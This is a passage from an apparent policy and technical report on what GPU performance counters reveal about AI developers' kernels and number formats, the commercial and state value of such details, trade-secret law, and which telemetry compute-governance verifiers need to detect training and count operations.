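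In this arrangement, only 112 of the 132 multiprocessors use their tensor cores, so tensor activity across the chip cannot exceed 85%. If those 112 keep their tensor cores busy 80% of the time, the chip average is 68%. Multiprocessor activity would stay near 100%, and the NVLink fields would show traffic throughout. An observer with only these averages could suspect that communication and arithmetic overlap, but a kernel that runs at 68% on every multiprocessor would give the same tensor reading.

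Counts for each multiprocessor would settle the question, because 20 of them would show no tensor work. The average and the maximum might be enough. If tensor activity is 80% on the busiest multiprocessor and 68% on average, about 15% of the multiprocessors, or 20 on this chip, are doing no tensor work. This estimate assumes that the others share the load evenly.

A per-kernel profile could give the number more simply, because it includes the thread block count for each launch. A communication kernel with 20 long-running blocks would stand out. However, a profiler that runs kernels one at a time would remove the overlap it was meant to observe. It would also have to handle a kernel that waits for messages from other GPUs.

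### Matching a profile to a known library

To recognise a kernel, an analyst first needs reference profiles. The analyst runs public kernels, such as those in cuBLAS, cuDNN (NVIDIA's deep-learning library) and FlashAttention, on the same GPU model with inputs of many sizes. For each run, the analyst records the instruction mix, the number of threads, the registers per thread, the shared memory and the memory traffic at each level. The analyst can then compare the unknown kernel's profile with these references. In *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs*, McDougall, Davies and colleagues (2025) similarly match whole applications by the order of their kernels.

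A close match identifies the library, or at least its design. A mismatch shows only that the kernel is not in the collection. The kernel may be secret, but the mismatch may also come from a newer library version, a different compiler or an input size that the analyst did not test.

Such innocent mismatches would be common. FlashAttention-4 was up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13, but NVIDIA has since added many of its techniques to cuDNN, and the two now perform similarly. An analyst with profiles of the old cuDNN could mistake the new one for a developer's own kernel, or for FlashAttention-4. The FlexAttention feature in PyTorch, an AI framework, lets users define their own attention patterns on top of FlashAttention-4. Each pattern can produce a somewhat different kernel, even if the user hasn't written any GPU code.

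The collection would also have to be large. Zadouri and colleagues note that earlier FlashAttention versions typically required developers to compile hundreds of kernels for different variants of attention. The matches can also narrow down the model's design if the profile shows an unusual combination of sizes, such as DeepSeek-V3's 192 dimensions for queries and 128 for values, which the FlashAttention-4 benchmarks include.

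### Four levels of disclosure

A counter report could reveal that a custom kernel exists, how efficient it is, which general technique it uses, or how to rebuild it. Each of these usually requires more detailed data than the one before.

Interval averages reveal little about whether a custom kernel exists. Shah and colleagues report that optimised matrix kernels reach 80–90% of the H100's peak, and the best public attention kernel reaches 75%. A training run that averaged above 85% would therefore be remarkable. Below that level, an average does not show whether a developer used its own kernels or well-chosen public ones.

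Changes in efficiency are easier to see. Suppose an H100 spends 80% of its time on matrix kernels with 75% tensor activity and 20% on FlashAttention-2 with 35% tensor activity, for an average of 67%. If the developer switches to an attention kernel that reaches 70%, attention takes half as long, the average rises to 74%, and the GPU processes 11% more tokens a second. Tokens per busy tensor cycle stay the same, whereas a switch to a narrower number format would raise them. An observer with averages and token counts could therefore tell when the improvement happened and that the tensor cores spent less time waiting, but not whether the cause was a better attention kernel, better matrix kernels or faster communication.

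A kernel's average throughput is a poor guide to which techniques it uses. Shah and colleagues tested FlashAttention-3 on an H100, removing one technique at a time. The full kernel reached 661 trillion operations a second. It reached 582 trillion without the overlap between softmax and matrix multiplication within each group of warps, and 570 trillion without specialised warps. Those two results are 59% and 58% of the chip's peak, and ordinary variation in clock speed could hide the difference between them.

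Occasionally, tensor activity measured for a single kernel is enough to reveal a technique, even if the report omits the instruction mix. On a B200, attention's matrix multiplications and exponentials take equal time when the head size is 128. A kernel that alternated between them could not exceed 50% tensor activity, or 57% if it avoided a quarter of the exponentials without adding other work. An attention kernel with 71% tensor activity must therefore be overlapping the two.

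Counter values alone are not enough to rebuild a kernel. A profile gives the number of threads and registers and the amount of shared memory, which together limit the possible block sizes, but not the order of the instructions, the points where warps wait for one another or the order in which blocks cover the matrix. However, a complete Nsight Compute report can reveal much more than selected counter values because it can include the kernel's machine instructions next to their counts, giving anyone who receives the file most of what they need to copy the kernel.

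A capable team that knows the general technique could get close to a working copy without the missing details, given some engineering time. *GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026) describes a GPU simulator whose developers wrote a simplified FlashAttention-4 from the published design. Its simulated speed was comparable to the published figures, but the developers had no B200 to test it on and call this a coarse check. According to *Sim-FA* (2026), the block sizes and number of pipeline stages in FlashAttention-3 came from profiling different choices. A competitor could repeat that search on its own chips.

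| What the recipient learns | Interval averages | Per-kernel counters |
|---|---|---|
| A custom kernel exists | Only if activity exceeds what public kernels reach | Suggested by a mismatch, after ruling out new library versions and unusual inputs |
| How efficient it is | For the whole workload, not for one kernel | Yes |
| Which general technique it uses | Rarely; a steady mix of communication and arithmetic is a hint | Often |
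| How to rebuild it | No | Not from counts alone; largely, if the report includes machine instructions |

### What counter-based attacks have recovered

Security researchers have spent years extracting secrets from GPU counters, mostly when two users share a GPU. The attacker runs a program and reads only that program's counters, which change when the victim's program competes with it for cache or memory.

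Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues extended their 2018 attack in *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (2019). Their spy program recovered the internal structure of a neural network in another program on the same GPU by reading counters for memory traffic, cache hits, integer and floating-point instructions, pipe use and stall reasons. The researchers describe its accuracy as high. They confirmed the leak on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs and reported detailed results for one, a GTX 745 desktop card. NVIDIA responded with a security advisory, and its drivers later restricted the counters to administrators.

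*Leaky DNN* (Wei et al., 2020) describes an attack on a model during training. The attack recovered the sequence of layers and some of each layer's settings from the delays and counter changes that occur when a GPU switches between two users' programs.

Later attacks need less access or use other readings. *InferNet* (2023) needs no administrator rights and predicts a model's architecture from aggregate figures such as the number of kernel calls, memory use and clock speed. *NVBleed* (2025) examines leaks through NVLink, where one counter gives the total bytes a GPU has received from other GPUs. It cites eight earlier studies in which performance counters leaked information.

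*TEXAS*, Motta's 2026 master's thesis, identifies workloads on a shared GPU without using counters. Two small spy programs time their own memory operations, and a classifier interprets the delays. Motta tested 30 workloads in five categories, including language models, image models and cryptocurrency mining, on three consumer GPUs. The classifier's F1 score for identifying a workload's category was above 0.90. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. For identifying individual models, the score ranged from 0.63 for those with similar structures to 0.96 for distinctive ones.

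All these attacks recovered a model's identity or structure, as does WAVE, which reads per-kernel counters directly. None recovered a kernel technique, but this is only mildly reassuring because none tried to, and most worked from indirect traces on a shared chip. A cloud host or an inspector would read the developer's counters directly, with far less noise. Shah and colleagues' weakened kernels would be a good test of whether counters reveal technique, since they do the same arithmetic and differ only in technique.

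### How long a kernel technique stays secret

Developers could worry less about disclosure if competitors would soon have equally good kernels anyway, and some evidence suggests they would. Zadouri and colleagues worked with NVIDIA's engineers to bring FlashAttention-4's techniques into cuDNN from versions 9.13 and 9.14 in 2025, before their paper appeared in March 2026. By September 2026, *MpFA* had described a low-precision attention kernel for Blackwell that also gives different warps separate roles. DeepSeek open-sourced its communication kernels in February 2025, so its method for reserving multiprocessors is public too.

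Faster kernels also appear soon after public ones are released. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that beat FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average over 24 test cases, about half a year after the FlashAttention-4 paper. The new kernel removes almost all of the running corrections in softmax. It was 13% faster in the forward pass without masking, but 1.5% slower when each token could use only earlier ones, as in a language model.

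A kernel written for one chip may run inefficiently on the next, or not at all. FlashAttention-2 reached 73% of peak on the A100 but only 35% on the H100, and FlashAttention-3 does not run on the B200. The general techniques last longer than the code, as warp specialisation and overlapping did when they carried over from Hopper (H100) to Blackwell (B200).

AI tools are making kernels easier to write. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) used generative AI to help develop the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. *AVO* (2026), a paper on autonomous search by AI agents, says that improving on FlashAttention-4 takes deep hardware expertise, broad exploration and repeated debugging and profiling. Agents are well suited to the repetitive work, and *CAKE* (2026) combines them with a compiler to develop kernels. Zadouri and colleagues also cut the time to compile a forward kernel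 from 55 seconds to 2.5, so a person or an agent can try many more versions in a day.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns techniques that their inventors published. NVIDIA's engineers had the FlashAttention team's help, and Jay Shah, who co-wrote the faster kernel of 2026, also worked on FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4. The evidence is therefore more useful for estimating how fast a known technique spreads than for estimating how soon a rival would rediscover a secret one.

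Outsiders seem most likely to rediscover a technique when a published hardware limit points to it. Anyone who compares the B200's tensor and exponential rates can see that exponentials will limit the speed of attention. A technique that depends on a developer's own model or network gives outsiders fewer clues, so it could stay secret for longer. AI agents also make a small leak more useful, because a rival that learned only a better kernel's tensor activity could give its agents that figure as a target.

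## What these details are worth to a competitor or a state

One argument for letting verifiers see a developer's total compute is that a rival would gain little from knowing the total and a great deal from knowing how the developer made its computing efficient. Measured savings partly support this, but the argument understates the value of the total, and the value of a technique depends heavily on whether the rival already has it.

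### How well outsiders know the totals

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, keeps a database of more than 3,500 models and estimates the training compute of many of them. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the group prefers to count operations from a model's size and training data. If the developer hasn't published those, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak rate and the share of that peak that large runs usually reach (30–50%).

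Epoch gives each estimate a 90% interval, which is a factor of three either way for well-documented models, ten for those that need some guesswork and 31 for those that rest mostly on guesses. Outsiders often don't know the number format, which is one of the inputs. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one V100 for a week, the estimate could change fourfold depending on the precision and whether the tensor cores were used.

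Compute is hardest to estimate for the newest models. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos at around 10²⁷ operations, a guess based on the company's total chip supply, because its author found no reliable estimates for recent models. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a similar figure, 1.3 × 10²⁷, for a 2026 frontier model.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Basis |
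|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, from hardware and training time; low precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, from benchmarks and hardware; low precision |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, which lists it as the largest known run |
| Claude Mythos | About 10²⁷ | Speculation from Anthropic's chip supply |

Outsiders know the size of whole fleets better than the size of single runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. For all five developers it covers, both ends of the interval are within a factor of 1.7 of the central estimate. OpenAI's fleet is easier to estimate because the company discloses its power capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts at that date.

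Spending is also becoming public. Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing includes plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the two figures presumably cover different things.

An exact compute total for one run would therefore replace a guess that might be wrong by a factor of three or ten. That matters more to a regulator with a compute threshold than to a rival deciding how many chips to buy. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so an error of a factor of three equals about eight months of growth.

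A rival learns more from the total by comparing it with the model's performance. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, although GPT-5 was better at tasks such as coding and search. With exact totals, competitors would have known this for certain, and known that a large efficiency gain was available. The comparison can also expose a weakness. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model without gaining a clear lead, and some observers suspect that it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

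Developers also treat total training compute as sensitive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the training compute, hardware and model design, citing competition and safety.

### What the techniques save

Narrow number formats give the largest well-measured savings among the techniques that counters can reveal. *FP8-LM* (2023), from Microsoft, reports that its FP8 software trained a 175-billion-weight model on H100s 75% faster than a widely used BF16 program. *Quartet II* (2026) reports that training whole models in FP4 was 1.48 times as fast as in BF16 at 3.3 billion weights and 1.68 times as fast at 11 billion.

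These gains are well below the fourfold difference between the B200's peak rates in FP4 and BF16, because a narrower format speeds up only part of the work. In a test on an RTX 5090 gaming card, FP4 raised the training speed of a 1.1-billion-weight model from 28,000 to 52,000 tokens a second. About 60% of the FP4 run's time went on operations that the FP4 recipe doesn't change. The multiplications must therefore have become about three times as fast. Even if they took no time, the whole program would run only about three times as fast as in BF16. Larger models spend a greater share of their time on multiplication, so they should gain more.

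In serving, the savings recur with every request. If a model uses 100 billion weights per token and runs on a B200 at 60% of the chip's peak, reading a million prompt tokens takes 74 seconds in FP8 and 37 in FP4. At $3.20 per chip-hour, that costs 6.6 cents in FP8 and 3.3 cents in FP4. A real server would save somewhat less than half, for the same reason that training does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development, so a cut in serving costs would apply to about half of its compute.

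Kernel tuning usually saves less, because each kernel accounts for only part of the running time. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for improving programs, had made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

AI systems can show far bigger speedups on test programs. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reports speedups of roughly threefold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52-fold for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The starting code probably leaves much more room for improvement than kernels that experts have already tuned, so a 52-fold speedup on a real run is unlikely.

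A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the estimated size of Grok 4's, can be used to convert these percentages into dollars. On B200s that reach 40% of their BF16 peak, it would take 154 million chip-hours. At $3.20 per chip-hour, that would cost $494 million, close to Epoch AI's figure of about $500 million for Grok 4.

| Change | Chip-hours saved | Money saved |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 to FP4, at the speedups in *Quartet II* | 50–62 million (32–40%) | $160–200 million |
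| Attention kernel twice as fast, where attention takes 20% of the time | 15 million (10%) | $49 million |
| One kernel 23% faster, as in Gemini's training | 1.5 million (1%) | $5 million |
| Mixture of experts that uses 1/30 of its weights per token instead of 1/8 | 77 million (50%) | $247 million |

*Savings on a BF16 run of 154 million B200-hours at an assumed $3.20 an hour. The FP4 row assumes that speedups on models of up to 11 billion weights carry over to larger ones.*

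The last row is the least certain. It relies on an estimate in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that a mixture of experts using an eighth of its weights per token is worth as much as tripling a dense model's compute, and that using a thirtieth is worth as much as a sixfold increase. If that is roughly right, knowing the ratio of total to active weights is worth more than knowing the number format. An observer could estimate that ratio from averages and a token count.

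All these figures assume a rival that isn't using the technique yet. One that already trains in FP8 would save much less by moving to FP4. A 1.68-fold speedup is valuable, but it equals less than four months of growth in compute at the fivefold annual rate.

The counters would reveal little about the biggest efficiency gain on record in recent years. Epoch AI estimates that training models to reason through problems at length cuts the pretraining compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a developer's pretraining spending falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on later training stays at $2 million. The skill lies in choosing problems and rewarding good answers, neither of which the counters record. A host might notice from heavier memory traffic that the chips spend more of a training run generating text, but it would learn only that the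 developer uses this general approach.

### Knowing that FP4 works and knowing how

If a rival learns from a counter report only that a leading developer trains in FP4, it mainly gains confidence that FP4 works at full scale. The model in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* closely tracked an FP8 counterpart, but training it took only about 7 × 10²³ operations. The Grok 4 run was about 700 times as large. NVIDIA has since used the format for larger open models, but their training runs were still far smaller than Grok 4's.

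Small trials can't close that gap, because problems with FP4 appear late. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared recipes in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, using an 8-billion-weight dense model and a 30-billion-weight mixture of experts with 3 billion active weights. When they ran every layer of the dense model in FP4, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. On the mixture of experts, weaker recipes often looked better early on, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

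The value of the news depends on what the rival would have done without it. Suppose a developer thinks FP4 has an even chance of working on its next run, where success would save $160 million and failure would waste $250 million of computing. The expected result is a loss of $45 million, so the developer stays with BF16. If it then learns that a competitor has succeeded and raises its estimate to 90%, the expected result becomes a gain of $119 million and it switches. But if its engineers can spot trouble early and return to BF16, so that failure costs only $50 million, FP4 was already worth trying at even odds, and the news makes them more confident without changing the plan.

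A competitor that learns from a counter report that a lab uses FP8 still has to work out how to implement it. FP8-LM also reports that its software was 37% faster than NVIDIA's own FP8 library. By those figures, NVIDIA's library was about 28% faster than BF16 on a task where FP8-LM's software was 75% faster. A competitor that knew only to use FP8 could have ended up with either speedup.

The computing needed to find a good recipe is cheap, though. Training the 8-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²² operations, or roughly $47,000 at the prices above. A hundred such trials would cost about $5 million, against a possible saving of $160 million. A rival can't so easily buy the time of engineers who know which trials to run, or the months it takes to repeat them at larger sizes. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer, describes such experiments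 as essential before a developer commits to a long and costly run. Many of them fail, and a developer's knowledge of which ones fail is also a secret.

News of a result seems to have prompted competitors to act in some cases. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, and showed that performance rose with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing time for each answer, but it withheld the method. DeepSeek previewed a similar model two months later and published R1, along with its training method, in January 2025. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so it is unclear how much the announcement influenced it.

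There is no equally clear case for number formats. DeepSeek published its FP8 recipe in December 2024, and in April 2025 Meta said that it was training Llama 4 Behemoth in FP8. It is unclear whether knowing only that DeepSeek used FP8 would have influenced Meta, because NVIDIA had promoted FP8 training since it introduced the H100 in 2022, and DeepSeek had also published its method.

### Why the secrets may not last

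Much of what a counter report could reveal is already public. DeepSeek has published its recipe and communication kernels, and OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in MXFP4. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to publish FP4 recipes, since developers who can use the format have a reason to buy newer chips.

Published recipes also improve quickly. About a year after NVIDIA described its method, Agrusa and colleagues combined it with techniques from other groups and brought FP4's training loss (the model's prediction error) closer to BF16's. On the mixture-of-experts model, the final difference fell by 0.36 percentage points, to less than 0.81%. The new recipe still needs some layers in BF16. A competitor that stole NVIDIA's recipe before publication would have had a head start of months.

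Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* makes a similar point about whole models, concluding that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year. Staff carry knowledge between firms even faster. Douglas worked at DeepMind before joining Anthropic, and California, where many AI developers are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Engineers who change jobs are not allowed to take confidential files or disclose trade secrets, but they remember which approaches worked, which is far more information than a table of averages contains.

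This is a good reason not to treat every format reading as a vital secret, but a weaker reason to publish them all. A few months' lead on an unpublished technique could last for an entire training run, and by the figures in the table above, one run's savings are in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What Anthropic withheld from METR's report

A recent case shows what internal information a leading developer will share with an outside evaluator. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, the training compute in each domain and the benchmark scores of internal models, and let it interview staff.

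Anthropic then had the right to redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Mowshowitz notes that the removed material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

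METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR had the same rights for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

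The episode supports the view that bare facts can be valuable, since Anthropic's stated worry extended to evidence in an outsider's summary, which reveals far less than source code. It is not strong proof, because redacting is easy, readers can't check whether the hidden material would help a rival, and a firm preparing to sell shares has other reasons for discretion. METR's public description also doesn't mention hardware counters. Still, a developer that redacts internal research metrics from a friendly evaluator's report would probably object to a report that uses hardware counters to show when it switched to a new number format.

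### When a counter reading is a trade secret

American law gives a developer some protection if such a reading leaks. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Proper means include independent discovery and reverse engineering.

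A published FP8 recipe is not a trade secret. The choice of which layers in an unreleased model stay in BF16 could be one, and so could a list of recipes that didn't work. The fact that a developer trains in FP4 is harder to classify. It has value if competitors would act on it, but a court might find that anyone in the field could have guessed it.

A 1970 US appeals court ruling suggests how courts might treat someone who reconstructs a technique from counters. The court ruled against photographers who had flown over a half-built DuPont chemical plant, whose layout could have revealed a secret process to an expert. It held that their method was improper even though they had broken no other law. A cloud host that reads counters to find faulty chips and then uses the readings to copy a customer's kernel might face the same objection, although the result would depend on the terms of the customer's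 contract.

A trade secret survives disclosure to an inspector who has a duty to keep it confidential. The leading US case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which Monsanto had given the environmental regulator test data on its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are a form of property, and that an owner loses this property by disclosing it to people with no obligation to protect it. Monsanto could claim compensation for the government's later use of data it had submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted after the law changed to allow wider use. A developer should therefore settle confidentiality terms before sharing any readings.

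A developer could more easily show a court that it had taken reasonable measures to keep its information secret if it chose an inspector that limits what each staff member knows. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), for example, describes six levels of sensitivity, from public to siloed within the organisation, that set such limits.

Chip vendors are more awkward recipients because some of them may also compete with the developers whose data they receive. McDougall and colleagues explain that chip designers want the data because public benchmarks don't show how heavily closed systems such as GPT, Gemini and Claude load the tensor cores and memory, or what number formats they use in service. Better chips would benefit the developers too, but NVIDIA trains its own models, and Google competes directly with some of the companies that rent its TPUs. If a developer lets a vendor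 receive format-specific readings without a confidentiality agreement, it weakens any later claim that it kept them secret.

Legal cases so far have concerned people who allegedly took files. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The stolen documents covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, so efficiency was a large part of their value. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that former employees had taken source code and knowledge of its data-centre operations to OpenAI. A judge dismissed the first version of that complaint in February 2026 because it did not adequately allege wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. Neither case depended on a number format or telemetry. A developer would also find it hard to prove that a rival switched to FP4 because of a leaked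 report rather than NVIDIA's published papers, and a court could not remove the knowledge the rival had gained.

### What a state could learn

A foreign government would look in the same readings for signs of scientific computing, such as weather forecasting, aircraft design or the simulation of nuclear weapons. AI training uses hardly any 64-bit (FP64) arithmetic, so sustained activity in DCGM's FP64 fields points to this kind of work. The fields can't distinguish between these uses, but an analyst who knows which institute runs the machine could make a good guess, and the dates of busy periods might reveal a project's schedule. Low readings are weaker evidence that no such work is running, because NVIDIA's cuBLAS library can emulate FP64 arithmetic with integer tensor instructions, and some simulations would therefore raise the integer field instead.

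Number formats can also reveal how far a country is stretching a limited supply of chips. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and foreign analysts try to estimate what Chinese developers can do with the chips they have. A fleet of 100,000 H100-class chips running at 40% of its peak performs about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 120 days in BF16, and twice that in FP8. An analyst who knew the number of chips but not the format could therefore misjudge the fleet's output by a factor of two. Heavy low-precision work with few idle chips would suggest that chips are the main constraint and that tighter export controls would hurt, while many idle chips would suggest that power, networking or software is holding the country back.

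Governments can also learn from missing readings. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. If a country reported double-precision activity for all its data centres except one, other governments could draw the same kind of inference about that one.

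## Which counters a compliance check needs

Verifiers would need to establish different facts under different proposed AI rules, and each fact requires different readings. The international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would restrict training above certain sizes but allow inference, so its inspectors would need to know whether a chip is being used for training. To enforce a compute threshold, verifiers need a count of operations. If an operator declares in advance what its chips will run, the verifier has to check that they run nothing else. A developer that accepts one of these checks need not hand over the readings for the others, and some readings reveal far more about the developer's techniques than others.

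### Is this chip training a model?

Nine basic NVML signals, read once a second, are usually enough to tell whether a workload is training, and none of them is specific to a number format. Rahman and Tajdari recorded these signals during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers cut the recordings into short windows and described each one with 166 statistics, including average power, growth in memory use and how regularly the power rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then labelled each window as training or not, and was right 98.2% of the time with 30-second windows.

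Training stands out partly because its backward pass makes it use roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same tokens. Training also repeats the same step, so the readings show a repeating pattern.

Rahman and Tajdari also built a two-stage version of the classifier. The first stage uses the absolute levels of memory and power to decide whether a workload is AI. The second uses only the shape and rhythm of the readings to separate training from inference. Absolute levels are the readings most likely to hint at a model's size or number format, so the second stage, which addresses the verifier's main question, does not need the most sensitive data.

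More detailed measurements would not necessarily work better. On an H100, the researchers tested whether the number of operations per byte of memory traffic could identify training on its own. Of 286 non-training workloads, 101 fell within the range that training occupies. Operations per byte can help reveal fused kernels and narrow number formats, but it is less useful here than simpler measurements for identifying training.

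Even with 98.2% accuracy, the classifier would produce many false alarms in a large data centre. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the windows that contained no training. At that rate, 10,000 chips serving users would produce about 300 false flags every 30 seconds, so a verifier would have to ignore isolated flags and look for chips that stay flagged. The tests also used no more than eight GPUs at a time, and the disguised workloads ran in PyTorch without custom GPU code, so it is unclear how well the method works on a cluster of thousands of GPUs running a developer's own kernels.

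The operator's software reads the NVML signals, so the check's result also depends on protecting them from tampering. Rahman and Tajdari call for a path from chip to monitor that the operator can't alter, a cryptographic signature on every reading, and proof that the monitoring program is genuine. Kimpson and colleagues note that there are not yet any tamper-resistant read paths or monitoring firmware that can prove it is genuine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) instead assumes that the verifier can trust neither the host nor the chip, and looks for signs of training in timing and memory behaviour.

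A verifier can also measure power with its own meter. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the chip changes the model's weights at the end of a step. The update is probably limited by memory speed, so the chip draws less power during it.

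In both studies, accuracy falls when the operator disguises its training, to below 50% in the hardest cases.

A classifier can also mislabel ordinary workloads that were not in its training data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp and ran them on new recordings from the same model of GPU. One labelled every window of ordinary prompt processing as training, while the other mislabelled only 2.4% of the windows this way. An inspector who bought a ready-made classifier could not know in advance which result to expect.

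### How much computing was done?

A verifier can recognise training without knowing the number format, but it can't convert tensor activity into operations without it.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 B200s for 70 days at 40% of their peak rate. The chips perform 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations in BF16, 1.1 × 10²⁶ in FP8 and 2.2 × 10²⁶ in FP4. Under a threshold of 10²⁶, the developer would have to report to the regulator if it trained in FP8 but not if it trained in BF16, even though the number of chips, the running time and the tensor activity would be the same.

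US Executive Order 14110, rescinded in January 2025, counted a four-bit multiplication the same as a 32-bit one. The EU's AI Act also counts FP4 and FP32 operations equally. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Read literally, the Act leaves out integer arithmetic, but that matters little as long as INT8 remains a poor choice for training large models.

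Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer can estimate training compute from the number of chips, the running time, the peak rate and the utilisation. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%. On a B200, using the peak rate for the wrong number format would make it wrong by a factor of two or four.

Since October 2022, US export controls on AI chips have scored each chip by multiplying its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the format. The main limit is 4,800. An A100 scores 4,992 in both FP16 (312 × 16) and INT8 (624 × 8).

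| Rule | Unit | Main threshold | Weight of an FP4 operation compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | Integer or floating-point operations in training | 10²⁶ | Equal |
| EU AI Act | Floating-point operations in training | 10²⁵ | Equal |
| US chip export controls | Peak trillions of operations a second × bits | 4,800 | One quarter |

The export controls apply this weighting to chips, not to training runs. A training threshold that used it would remove much of the conflict between verifier and developer. The 70-day run in the example comes to 8.7 × 10²⁶ bit-weighted operations in BF16, FP8 and FP4 alike, because the B200's peak rate doubles each time the width halves. The verifier could calculate that total without knowing the format, using tensor activity, clock speed and time, all of which DCGM Exporter publishes by default.

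However, a bit-weighted threshold would be a worse guide to what a model can do. Training a given model on given data takes about the same number of operations in any format, but each operation would count for only a quarter as much in FP4 as in BF16. A developer using FP4 could therefore do four times as much training under the same cap. With the recipe Agrusa and colleagues published, an FP4 model's loss comes within 1% of a BF16 model's. Bit-weighting is therefore better suited to rules meant to limit hardware use than to rules meant to catch capable models.

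It also works less well on newer chips. Rubin scores 64,000 in BF16 but 140,000 in both FP8 and FP4, so the verifier would still have to know whether the developer was using BF16 or a narrower format.

### What a declared format is worth to the verifier

The developer wants to keep its number format secret, but a verifier with an ordinary threshold needs to know the format to get an accurate count. Kimpson and colleagues' work on power readings shows how much the count depends on the format. On an A100, the possible energy per operation spans a 25-fold range if the verifier doesn't know the format, but only a twofold range if it knows the work is in FP16.

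The researchers used these ranges to set a limit on undeclared work. They assume that a verifier has a trusted power meter and that an operator really does all the computing it declares. The limit is the most additional work that could have run without making the power reading look too high, expressed as a multiple of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format over the same period.

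Two things limit the additional work. One is energy:

**(u × (r_high − r_low) + w) ÷ r_hidden**

Here u is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, and r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy each declared operation might take. The term w is the uncertainty in the chip's idle power divided by its peak rate, and r_hidden is the least energy an undeclared operation could take. The formula gives a large result when the verifier is very unsure how much energy the declared work should use, because any energy that work might have used but did not could have gone to undeclared work.

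The other limit is time, because undeclared work can run only while the chip isn't busy with declared work. If the undeclared work is in INT8, which runs at twice the FP16 rate, this limit is (1 − u) × 2. The smaller of the two limits applies.

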